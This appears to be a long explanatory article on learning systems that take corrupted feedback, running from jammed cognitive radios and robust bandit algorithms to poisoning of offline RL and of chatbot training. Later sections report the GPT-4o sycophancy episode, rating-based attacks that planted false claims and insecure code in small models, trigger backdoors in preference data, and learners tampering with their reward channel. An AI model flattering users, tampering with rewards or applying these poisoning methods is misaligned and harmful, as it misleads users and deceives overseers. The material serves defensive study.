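LightGBM and the monthly method use different learning algorithms as well as different updates, so retraining may not explain the whole gap between them. But the gap grew from about 4 points in 2014 to 47 in 2016 and 2017, so updating probably accounts for most of it. A method designed for drift can end up worse than a detector that never changes, as CADE did.

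A fixed detector can also become outdated more slowly if it uses several kinds of evidence. When Kamol and colleagues combined the code features with other information, such as what each app did when it ran, LightGBM's score for 2018 to 2025 rose from 35.7 to 47.9. The results varied greatly from year to year, and both collections contain a larger share of malware than many real systems encounter, so the exact scores may not hold in everyday use.

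### When a fixed choice stays good

Drift does not harm a fixed system if the best option stays the same. In the running example, the property that stopped a false noise reading from changing the encryption level also keeps that choice correct when the noise really changes. A radio that chose strong encryption years ago still has the right setting, and needs new measurements only to choose its modulation.

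An option with a large lead can remain the best even if the options drift separately. Zhang uses this to decide which options a learner can safely stop checking. If no option's average can move by more than *V* over the whole run, an option that starts more than 2*V* behind can never catch up. With fast modulation, strong encryption scores 0.79 and weak encryption 0.64. If *V* is 0.07, strong encryption can fall no lower than 0.72 and weak encryption can rise no higher than 0.71, so the radio never needs to try weak encryption again. Zhang warns against using this rule without a reliable limit on the drift, because the radio might permanently discard an option that later becomes the best.

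How much a fixed system loses depends on how much its environment changes. Haque and colleagues repeated their malware test on an older collection called API Graph, training on apps from 2012. LightGBM's score fell from 86.0 in 2013 to 66.8 in 2014, then averaged 68.2 from 2015 to 2018. The apps' features changed relatively little in those later years, so the fixed detector lost almost nothing after its initial drop.

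Age alone did not determine the losses in the newer collection either. Performance fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and fell again between 2023 and 2024. Some malware families, such as airpush and smsreg, kept fairly stable features throughout. But only ten of the 1,380 families appeared in every year from 2013 to 2024, and many later families were absent from the training data of a detector trained at the start.

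## Designs between one observation and continuous learning

A radio can keep up with drift by measuring its environment again and repeating the offline search, without learning from its own trials. Repeating the search still does not let an attacker spoil one configuration and spare the others. But measuring takes time and energy, so the designer has to decide how often it is worth doing.

### How often to measure

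The following model is an illustration and does not come from the literature. Suppose each measurement costs *k* points of score, and drift makes the radio's choice steadily worse, so that *t* seconds after a measurement it is losing *dt* points a second. If the radio measures every *L* seconds, drift costs it $dL^2/2$ points between measurements. Its average loss per second is

$$\frac{k}{L}+\frac{dL}{2}$$

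This is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives

$$L=\sqrt{\frac{2k}{d}}$$

With *k* = 8 and *d* = 0.01, the best interval is 40 seconds. The last column of the table is for the case where a false reading makes the radio lose a further 0.5 points a second until the next measurement.

| Interval | Measuring, per second | Drift, per second | Total, per second | Harm from one false reading |
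|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 40 seconds | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 20 |
| 80 seconds | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 40 |

An interval twice or half the ideal length raises the total by only a quarter, so rough estimates of *k* and *d* are good enough. The harm from a false reading is proportional to the interval. If the designer expects an attacker to fake one reading every 100 seconds, the expected harm is 0.005*L* points a second. This has the same effect as doubling *d* and shortens the best interval to about 28 seconds. If the attacker can fake every reading, measuring more often does not help.

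The radio can also vary the interval so that an attacker cannot predict the next measurement. The attacker then has to send its false signal for longer to be sure that it coincides with a measurement. Picking each interval at random between 20 and 60 seconds raises the average loss by about 4%, from 0.40 to 0.417.

Repeated measurement does not correct a model that makes wrong predictions. For that, the radio needs results.

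### Letting lessons expire

Clancy and Goergen recommend several safeguards for radios that learn from results. One is to re-evaluate learned beliefs constantly, for example with a moving average in which old results gradually lose influence.

Suppose a radio updates its estimate for each configuration by adding 90% of the old estimate to 10% of the latest result. An attacker has completely blocked 1,000 trials of fast modulation with strong encryption, so the estimate is 0.39. Once the attacker leaves, ten clean trials at 0.79 raise the estimate above the 0.64 for weak encryption. A radio that weighted all its results equally would need 1,667 clean trials.

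Letting old results expire also makes the attack easier. After 1,000 clean trials, the attacker has to block 601 trials to mislead the radio that weights all results equally, but only five to mislead the one that uses a moving average. Expiry therefore suits a radio that faces intermittent attacks, but it does little against a persistent attacker.

The radio still has to keep retrying configurations that look poor. At the same 10% exploration rate as before, the ten clean trials take about 300 transmissions.

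Expiry conflicts with Clancy and Goergen's advice that radios that cannot keep learning should learn only in a controlled environment. Controlled learning protects a radio because the learning ends before the radio enters the field, where the attacker is. Expiry makes the radio learn more, and makes it do so in the field.

A designer can get part of the benefit of both by bringing the radio back to the laboratory from time to time, much as developers of language models test an update before releasing it. Engineers discard old lessons at each visit, and the radio learns nothing from an attacker between visits, but it cannot respond to anything its current lessons do not cover. The engineers need to know how conditions in the field have changed, and a description of those conditions is the safest information to bring back, because an attacker could have corrupted a log of how each configuration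 performed.

### Checking lessons against theory and against other radios

A radio can also reject lessons that contradict established principles. In the running example, engineers know that encryption should barely affect the data rate. To make the radio choose weak encryption, an attacker has to cut the rate for strong encryption by more than 0.3. A radio that discards any lesson showing such a large effect will therefore never choose weak encryption.

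A strict check works, but it makes learning pointless for this setting, because a fixed rule requiring strong encryption would do the same. A looser check that tolerated a drop of 0.4 would still make the attack possible.

Clancy and Goergen warn that such rules are hard to write because correct lessons can look wrong. Shannon's theorems imply that a wider channel should carry more data if nothing else changes. A radio might still get less data through a wider channel, perhaps because the wider signal overlaps with a neighbour's. If a rule made the radio discard this lesson, it would keep using a channel that works badly.

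Another safeguard is to pool what several radios have learned. Clancy and Goergen suggest particle swarm optimisation, in which each radio acts on a weighted average of all the radios' hypotheses. Suppose ten radios weight all their hypotheses equally. If an attacker completely blocks strong encryption at three of them, the average score for strong encryption falls from 0.79 to 0.67, and all ten still choose it. If the attacker blocks it at four, the average falls to 0.63 and all ten switch to weak encryption, whereas only those four would have switched without pooling.

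An attacker who controls a radio can do more damage than one who jams it. Jamming cannot push the score below 0.39, but a captured radio can report any score. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, two captured radios that report 0 for strong encryption are enough to mislead the group. Clancy and Goergen warn more generally that influence over a few devices may decide the outcome for all the devices.

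One suggestion is that radios could eventually learn which neighbours to trust. A newcomer would start with little access to the shared channel and earn more by behaving well. This requires radios to recognise one another. Small quirks in a transmitter's signal can help identify it, but an attacker may be able to imitate them. Cryptographically protected identities are more reliable, but they would not stop a captured radio from using its own valid identity or from behaving well until other radios trusted its reports.

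### Learning despite some false results

Bandit theorists have designed algorithms that keep learning from trials but limit the harm from a given amount of tampering. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) has click fraud as one of its motivating examples. A company's bots can search for terms that bring up a rival's advertisement and never click on it. The advertising system then underestimates how often people click on the advertisement and shows the company's own instead.

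Under the corruption rules described earlier, the attacker sees the rewards, the learner's past choices and the probability of the learner drawing each option, but not which option the learner will draw next. *C* is the total corruption over all rounds.

Ordinary learners are vulnerable because they rely heavily on a few early results. Active arm elimination, for instance, tries the options in turn and permanently drops any whose results are clearly worse than another's. An attacker can get the best option dropped by corrupting the first few rounds, and the number of rounds needed grows only like log *T*, where *T* is the total number of rounds.

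If the learner is given *C*, it can add *C*/*n* to its margin of error after *n* tries. It then drops an option only if the evidence against that option would be strong enough even if all the tampering had affected it. But the wider margin delays the decision even when no one attacks. With a *C* of 100 and a lead of 0.15, the radio has to try each encryption level more than 1,333 times before it can drop the weaker one, and it loses at least 200 points in the process.

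Lykouris and colleagues reduce this drawback by running a fast learner and a slow one together. In each round, the slow learner makes the choice with probability 1/*C*, where *C* is the total corruption. The attacker doesn't know which learner will choose, so on average the slow learner encounters only about one unit of the corruption. Its conclusions are therefore more reliable, and when it drops an option, the fast learner has to drop it too.

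When the total corruption *C* is unknown, the method runs about log *T* learners over *T* rounds, each choosing half as often as the one before. A million rounds requires about 20 learners. If *C* is 1,000, the tenth learner, which makes about one choice in 1,024, receives about one unit of corruption and can correct the learners that choose more often. The number of rounds this correction takes grows with *C*, and so does the regret.

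In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) improved the guarantee with a simpler algorithm called BARBAR, short for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". In Lykouris and colleagues' guarantee, corruption multiplies the ordinary regret. In BARBAR's, it adds a separate term:

$$\text{regret}\;\lesssim\;KC+\sum_{a}\frac{(\log T)^2}{\Delta_a}$$

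where *K* is the number of options, $\Delta_a$ is how far option *a* falls short of the best, and the formula leaves out constants and smaller factors.

BARBAR works in periods that become exponentially longer. At the end of each period, it estimates how far each option falls short of the best one, and in the next period it tries each option a number of times inversely proportional to the square of that estimate. It never drops an option, so it will retry one that an attacker has made look bad. It bases each estimate only on the latest period. This is a form of expiry, but because the periods lengthen, an attacker has to corrupt more and more results to have the same effect.

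This design is weak because one badly corrupted period can erase everything the learner knew. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which the attacker makes the best option look worthless throughout one period. All the options then look equally good, and BARBAR has to spend the next, much longer period trying them all. The loss is about *K* − 1 times the corruption, so with ten options the learner loses about nine points for every point of corruption.

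The constants are also large. If BARBAR used those in the published proof to choose between two encryption levels, with a 5% chance of failure, it would try each level nearly 9,000 times before first comparing them. Over a million transmissions, even without an attacker, it would use weak encryption for nearly half of them and lose about 70,000 points. A designer could pick smaller constants, but the proof would no longer cover them.

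If the attacker interferes only at the start, a much simpler method works. The learner starts afresh after 1, 2, 4, 8 transmissions and so on. If the attacker leaves after 1,000 transmissions, the restart at 1,024 discards everything the attacker taught the learner. The radio restarts only about 20 times in a million transmissions. Gupta and colleagues show that the loss is about *C* plus the ordinary regret, ignoring logarithmic factors.

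No learner can avoid a loss of about *C*, even if it knows *C* in advance. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, and an attacker swaps their rewards at random in half of the first 2*C* rounds. During those rounds the two options look identical, so the learner can only guess, and it picks the worse option about *C* times.

These guarantees are therefore useful against attackers who interfere with a small part of the feedback. A jammer that cuts the score of strong encryption by 0.25 in every round causes a total corruption of 250,000 over a million rounds. A loss bound of 250,000 is uninformative because the radio can lose at most 150,000 in that time.

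The limit on what the attacker sees matters even more. Lykouris and colleagues point out that deterministic learners are not robust even to the attacker in their model, because it can predict each choice and corrupt the best option only when the learner is about to pick it. A jammer that reads packet headers has the same advantage over a randomised learner.

Later researchers have adapted the idea to other problems. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) lists versions for options linked in a graph, options the learner compares in pairs, and groups of learners that share information. It adds a version for systems that rank items in a list.

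A defender can do better if it knows how the attack works. Nika and colleagues studied a defender that repeatedly adjusts the settings of its defence. They found that its regret can fall from the order of √*T* to as little as log *T* when the true rewards vary at random and the attacker changes its strategy slowly.

### Evaluating one action while taking another

A different approach is to break the link between what a system does and what it receives feedback about. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) calls this *decoupled* reinforcement learning. The paper focuses less on outside attackers than on the risk that a program learning from rewards will discover an action that changes the reward signal itself, for instance by hijacking the channel that delivers it. An ordinary learner credits that action with the false reward and repeats it.

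In a decoupled design, the learner receives information about actions or situations other than its current one. The paper compares several ways to teach a learner what people value and finds two of them safest because of the structure of their feedback. One is learning from stories. A story about theft, for example, gives the same information whatever the learner is doing when it reads the story. The other is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a supervisor evaluates only part of the learner's experience.

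*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) turns the idea into a training method. At each step, the learner picks one action to take and, separately, one to ask about. An evaluator states how much it approves of the action asked about, and the learner updates only its assessment of that action.

A variation on the running example shows why this works. Suppose a trusted engineer can score any configuration from its description, and an attacker lowers the engineer's score by 0.25 whenever the radio is running strong encryption. The radio runs strong encryption half the time and weak encryption the other half.

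| What the radio asks about | Average score for strong encryption | Average score for weak encryption |
|---|---|---|
| The configuration it is running | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| A configuration picked separately | 0.665 | 0.515 |

In the top row, all the tampering affects the score for strong encryption, so the radio switches to weak encryption. In the bottom row, the radio runs strong encryption for half of its queries about each level. The tampering therefore lowers both averages by 0.125, and strong encryption keeps its lead of 0.15. Random choice gives this radio, on average, the same protection that an observe-once radio gets by using one reading for every configuration.

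The protection works only if the corruption does not depend on which action the evaluator is judging. If the attacker reads the questions and lowers only the scores for strong encryption, the averages return to 0.54 and 0.64 and the attack succeeds. The radio could prevent this by encrypting its questions.

The 2020 paper's experiments compare decoupled approval learners with ordinary ones to isolate the effect of decoupling. The ordinary learners differ only in that they always ask about the action they are taking. Both kinds pursue immediate approval and ignore later consequences, so any difference in how much they tamper must come from the decoupling. The evaluator is software that uses a network from another learner, whose tampering rate and performance serve as the ideal. The experiments also include an ordinary learner with a penalty for tampering. To apply the penalty, the researchers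 had to train a detector on labelled examples of tampering, which a designer may not have for a new kind of attack.

Decoupling also slows learning. In the radio example, the corruption no longer favours either level, but it adds noise. If the engineer's scores already vary by 0.1, the radio needs about two and a half times as many answers to reach the same accuracy.

The larger difficulty is finding an evaluator that can judge an action that has not been taken. A person often can, but a radio can measure its data rate under strong encryption only by transmitting with strong encryption, which a jammer within range can recognise. Decoupling therefore gives no protection against Clancy and Goergen's original attack unless the score comes from something other than a live trial.

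### Starting offline and continuing online

Many systems learn from logged data first and then improve through live trials. They use the log to avoid the worst early mistakes and the trials to correct errors they learned from it. But an attacker can mislead such a system at either stage, and an attack on the log may cause damage only after the live trials begin.

In *Offline Reward Perturbation Boosts Distributional Shift in Online RL*, Yu, Kang and Zhang (2024) designed an attack that alters some of the logged rewards so that the learner overestimates every action by a similar amount. The ranking of the actions stays the same, so the learner performs normally in tests before deployment.

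In the running example, suppose the log makes the radio overestimate all four configurations by 0.4:

| Modulation | Security level | True score | Estimate from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Weak | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Slow | Strong | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Fast | Weak | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| Fast | Strong | 0.79 | 1.19 |

The radio correctly starts with fast modulation and strong encryption. Accurate live results then lower its estimate for this configuration towards 0.79, and the other configurations begin to look better because the radio has not tested them. This unmanipulated feedback causes the radio to try them all, losing points on each, before it settles on the best one again.

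This attack defeats the conservative methods described earlier, which give low estimates to actions with little data. *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning*, an earlier version of the paper, gives results from four simulated tasks. In a small grid game, the average score at the start of live learning dropped from 0.65 to 0.3. In a walking task where the attacker changed only 2% of the records, the score dropped from about 3,800 to 2,500, while learners with a clean log stayed between 3,200 and 4,000. In a hopping task, the drop was smaller, from 3,000 to 2,600.

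The attacker can work out its changes by training a substitute model on the same log, so it does not need access to the victim's model or the live environment. However, the changes to individual records were large. In the hopping task, where rewards lie between 0 and 6, the attacker could alter the chosen rewards by 4 on average, so checking individual records might expose some of the changes. The learner also recovers eventually, because it keeps testing actions and nobody interferes with the live results.

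*Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, October 2026) describes an attack from which the learner may never recover. The learner is UCB with a *warm start*, meaning it treats logged results as if it had collected them itself. The attacker adds fake records to the log before deployment and does nothing afterwards. Each fake reward must be a valid value, such as a rating from one to five stars, and the attacker's effort is measured by the number of fake records.

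Fake bad results for an option lower its average and also shrink the bonus that UCB adds for rarely tried options, because the option now seems well tested. Suppose the radio's log has five honest results for each encryption level with fast modulation. The attacker adds 30 results that show strong encryption completely blocked, each scoring 0.39. This lowers the average for strong encryption to 0.45, and even after a million transmissions its bonus is only about 0.19. The total of 0.64 is just below what weak encryption earns, so UCB never tries strong encryption in that time. The radio loses about 150,000 points because of 30 false records, although all its live feedback is honest.

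Promoting a really bad option takes much more work. The attacker then also has to add fake praise for the target, and honest live results gradually dilute that praise. Zeng and colleagues prove that the number of fake records must grow roughly as

$$T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$$

if the target's true average is close to the bottom of the scale. The cheapest attack on UCB spends two-thirds of them on praising the target and one-third on running down its rivals.

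The attack was tested on film ratings from MovieLens. The target was *Glitter*, which only 11 of 669 viewers had rated four stars or higher, and the alternatives were the films with the most ratings. After the attack, UCB recommended *Glitter* in every live round of every test. When an attack instead altered live ratings, keeping them within the valid range, UCB still chose other films in nearly half of one million rounds.

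For ten films and a million rounds, their formula gives about 124,000 fake ratings, or 12% of the run, which a website might well notice. Over a billion rounds, the share drops to about 1.4%. The results also assume that the honest log is small and that the learner trusts every record in it. Zeng and colleagues suggest that designers could discount, filter or audit old records, but have not tested how well this works or how much of an honest log's benefit it would lose.

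One way to protect the log stage is to limit how much a few records can affect the result. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) does this with differential privacy, which adds randomness so that no single record makes much difference. The method can then guarantee a learner's choices and its expected total reward against a limited amount of poisoning.

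Another option is to make the learner keep exploring after deployment. If the radio with 30 false records picked an encryption level at random in 10% of its transmissions, it would take about 920 transmissions to collect the 46 clean results it needs to correct its average. But the correction would depend on live trials of strong encryption, and a jammer still within range could spoil every trial.

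## AI models that learn from their users

Developers can train the next version of a chatbot on users' ratings of its answers. Each rating is feedback on one answer, just as a radio's measured data rate is feedback on one configuration. A malicious user can therefore use ratings to try to steer the model, much as a jammer steers a radio.

### From a rating to a training signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Developers first train a base model on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The relative weights of the signals shape the model's behaviour,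 like the weights in the radio's objective function.

Each response the model gives is like a configuration the radio tries, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the feedback. Users read the response before they rate it, so a malicious user can use configuration-dependent manipulation, like a jammer that reads a packet's header before deciding whether to jam.

The user can also prompt the model for the output they want to rate, whereas the jammer has to wait until the radio tries strong encryption.

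### Frozen, batched and continuous updates

Developers differ in how soon they let ratings change a model:

| Type of model | Whose ratings can change it | Do they see the output first? | How soon a rating can take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen after training | People who rate outputs before release | Yes | Never, after release |
| Retrained on reviewed batches | Users and paid raters | Yes | At the next release, which for GPT-4o came about every ten weeks |
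| Updated continuously | Users | Yes | Within hours |

The answer in the third column is the same for all three, so manipulation remains possible whatever the update schedule. The schedule affects how long an attacker has to wait and how much the developer can check in the meantime. A frozen model resembles a radio that explores and then commits, because anyone who corrupted the ratings during training has already influenced it. Decoupled feedback, in which people rate an output chosen separately from the one they received, could change the answer in the third column, but only if raters could not tell which output their rating would affect.

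Some models also adjust to the inputs they receive, without using ratings, which is called *test-time adaptation*. Suppose a model checks customers' photos of parcels for water damage, and flags any photo that is more than 0.3 darker than normal on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Normal brightness is 0.5 in summer, but poor light in winter darkens every photo by 0.35. A model that kept using the summer standard would then flag a typical undamaged parcel, while one that compares each photo with the average of its batch would not.

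That adjustment lets an attacker affect other people's results. Suppose eight honest photos in a batch of ten have an average brightness of 0.5, and the attacker uploads two completely white ones. The batch average rises to 0.6. An honest photo at 0.25 is now 0.35 below average instead of 0.25, so the model wrongly flags it. This is a false observation, because the attacker shifts the standard for the whole batch and does not need to see how the model judges any photo. A fixed standard would prevent the attack, but the model would then make its winter mistakes.

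### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the harm, and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

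The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own, but its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company thinks user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable responses. It also says that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse. OpenAI does not say how much each change contributed.

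Some invented numbers show how honest ratings could do this. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan:

| Response | Main reward | User rating | Total with 20% weight on ratings | Total with 40% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the problems | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Praise scores highest once the ratings carry more than a third of the weight. The arithmetic is the same as for the jammed radio, but no one has to attack the system or lie. Users accurately report that they like the praise, but how much they like it is a poor measure of whether it helps them.

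*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes a related explanation from OpenAI's first statement, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users who rate an answer straight away cannot take into account the later effects of acting on it.

The checks before release did not stop the update. OpenAI's tests on fixed datasets generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new model. Such trials are partly based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a bias in the ratings could affect both the training and the test of whether it had worked. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision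 it later called wrong.

The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when user trials look good. Both provide evidence that does not depend on whether users liked the answer. The company could also undo the damage quickly because it still had the earlier version.

### Teaching a chatbot about an imaginary animal

A user can deliberately mislead a model through ordinary ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who could write prompts and rate responses but could not write the responses or edit the training data.

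One example uses an imaginary animal called a wag. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and then state either that wags live in the African jungle or that no such species exists. The attacker gives the false claim a thumbs-up and the true one a thumbs-down. The coin flip matters because training has little effect on a response the model already gives every time, and the attacker cannot reward one the model never gives.

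The trick produced a suitable mixture of responses. GPT-5 gave the attacker's version in 43% of trials, and the smaller Qwen 2.5-7B did so in 47%. Hillel and colleagues tested only whether GPT-5 would follow the instruction, and did not train it on the ratings.

The training experiments mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small public model, with simulated logs of 2,000 ratings, of which 200 were malicious. Training used KTO, a method that learns from separate positive and negative ratings. The test questions were about wags and did not mention a coin. When the model had to choose between a true and a false statement, it chose the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards. The figure rose to 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt.

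Random guessing would select the false statement half the time, so 51% is better evidence that the model had lost its preference for the truth than that it had acquired a firm false belief. The attack was also much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With up to 2,000 malicious ratings in a log of 5,000, the model went back to its original knowledge of wags and the news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, it gave the attacker's version in 16% of answers.

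Insecure code was easier to promote. The attacker rewarded programs that connected to a financial website without checking the site's security certificate, which could let someone intercept the data. When 200 of the 2,000 ratings were malicious, the model wrote code with this flaw in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the attack works better when it promotes something the model can already do than when it has to replace a fact.

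More honest ratings did not necessarily protect the model. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time with 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 honest ones. Hillel and colleagues found that the number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the log, and suggest that most honest ratings neither support nor oppose the attacker's claim. Similarly, honest results for one radio setting do not protect the average result for another. A rare topic is therefore a good target even in a very large log, because the attacker may supply nearly all the ratings about it.

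The model's score on a short exam covering many school and university subjects was about the same before and after training, so a developer who checked only for a loss of general ability would probably miss the attack.

These experiments show that small models can learn false claims from ratings, but they don't show how many ratings would be needed to change a commercial product. A company may combine ratings with other signals, remove suspicious accounts or have people review the data. The training method also mattered. When Hillel and colleagues used direct preference optimisation instead of KTO, with the same share of malicious data, the attacker's version appeared in 11% of two-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. The paper calls these effects comparable to KTO's, but they are much smaller.

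### Two ways to learn from comparisons

Developers often ask raters which of two responses is better, instead of asking for a score. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, they use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which predicts what raters would prefer. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, it predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability

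$$\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

For example, a lead of 2 points means a probability of 88%. The language model then writes new responses, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm, usually *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely, while a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point.

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, leaves out the separate reward model. It replaces $r_A-r_B$ with

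$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. DPO then adjusts the language model so that these differences match the raters' choices. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the difference is about 0.14, which implies that raters prefer A 53% of the time.

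Both methods can use a fixed set of comparisons, with no live users during training. PPO runs trials, but the reward model scores them. Every comparison records somebody's reaction to particular outputs, so neither method is like an observe-once radio. An attacker can reverse the comparisons that favour one kind of answer and leave the rest unchanged, as with the logged rewards described earlier.

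### Is offline training safer?

In most experiments on poisoned comparisons, the attacker tries to install a *backdoor*, which makes a model behave normally until a prompt contains a particular phrase, the trigger. The attacker adds the trigger to some prompts in the training data and swaps the preferred and rejected responses to those prompts. The model may then learn to refuse harmful requests unless they contain the trigger.

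Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, reported that an attacker could do this to DPO by poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or about 212 out of 42,537. Earlier attacks on PPO had needed about 4%. To reach the lower figure, Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a model on clean data and poisoned the comparisons on which it most strongly agreed with the raters. When they chose comparisons at random, the attack on DPO also needed about 4% to 5%, and in their own direct test, DPO and PPO were similarly vulnerable.

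To make this selection, the attacker needs a good substitute for the victim's model. Two of the models in the study, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, shared 22% of their most influential comparisons, but Llama 2 7B had almost none in common with either. The attack was also much harder without a trigger. Even with careful selection, the attacker then had to reverse about 25% of the comparisons.

A newer comparison shows a clearer difference between the methods. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned two stages of training. In the earlier stage, a model learned from example responses, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. In the later stage, it learned from comparisons through DPO or PPO. The table shows how often the finished model gave a harmful answer when the prompt contained the trigger:

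| What the attacker poisoned | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Only the example responses | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Only the comparisons | 100%, with 2% of them reversed | Near 0%, with 5% of them reversed |
| Both | 100%, with 0.5% of refusals and 1% of comparisons | High in the larger models, with 2% of refusals and 5% of comparisons |

PPO was therefore harder to attack through the comparisons alone. Clean training with PPO appeared to remove a backdoor from the earlier stage, but poisoned comparisons could bring it back. A developer who tested for each attack separately could conclude that both were harmless. In the DPO experiment, the combined attack altered only about 23 of the refusals.

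The DPO percentages come from Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model in the study. Under PPO, the same model resisted even the combined attack. The paper also attributes its detailed PPO results to Qwen3 1.7B, but it describes the combined attack in those results as largely successful, so it isn't clear which model produced them.

A reward model may help because it combines many comparisons into one scoring rule before the language model learns from them. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) says DPO lacks this smoothing effect and tends to overfit noisy data. Pathmanathan and colleagues similarly suspect that learning in two steps makes PPO more robust to carefully chosen poisoned data.

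Theory sometimes favours DPO instead. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated how many false comparisons an attacker must add to make a model adopt a target policy. For DPO, leaving out rounding, the number is at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{0.28}\,(D-\delta)^2-n$$

where *D* is the distance between the parameters of the starting model and those of the target, δ is the error the attacker will accept, *n* is the number of honest comparisons, and λ measures how strongly training penalises movement away from the start. If λ is 1, δ is 1 and there are 100 honest comparisons, a target at a distance of 10 needs at least 190 false ones. At a distance of 20, it needs nearly 1,200. Nika and colleagues compared this with an upper limit for RLHF and concluded that DPO becomes relatively harder to attack as the target gets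 further from the starting model.

The formula is of little use for a large set of comparisons because it subtracts the honest ones. With the 42,537 comparisons in Pathmanathan and colleagues' data, *D* would have to exceed about 110 before the formula ruled out any attack. The theory also assumes simple mathematical models and an attacker who knows the learning problem completely and can write new comparisons. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that an attacker who can only reverse existing labels has less freedom. The theory and the experiments do not necessarily conflict, because a backdoor leaves most of the model's behaviour unchanged and may therefore be a particularly easy target.

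Training offline gives developers time to inspect the data, but they have to know what to look for. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several ways of finding poisoned comparisons, and most failed. Removing the comparisons that were hardest for the model to fit missed most of the poisoned ones. Removing the easiest caught about 60% of the poisoned comparisons that had been carefully selected, but did not work well against those chosen at random.

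*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes removing the comparisons that would influence training most if someone reversed their labels. DPO makes this influence easy to calculate. Suppose the model agrees with a rater's choice with probability *p*. The honest label pushes the model towards that choice with strength proportional to 1 − *p*, and a reversed label pushes it away with strength proportional to *p*. Reversing the label therefore changes the push by (1 − *p*) + *p* = 1 unit, whatever the model has learned so far. The effect of this change depends on how the two responses differ.

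The developer has to decide how many comparisons to remove, and some of the most influential ones will be honest. A gentler version of the method keeps every comparison but gives the most influential ones less weight.

### A coding model updated every five hours

Some developers now update their models from live use several times a day. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post from March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes software for programmers, does this with its coding model Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from users' interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, and uses these to adjust all the model's weights. It releases the updated version only if it passes tests for significant loss of performance. The cycle takes about five hours.

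Cursor does this because it is easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. A model trained only on simulated tasks may adapt to users who don't behave like real ones. Live training removes that error, and because the cycle is short, the feedback comes from the same, or almost the same, version of the model that Cursor is updating.

The gains were modest in a trial comparing versions of Composer 1.5. The model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

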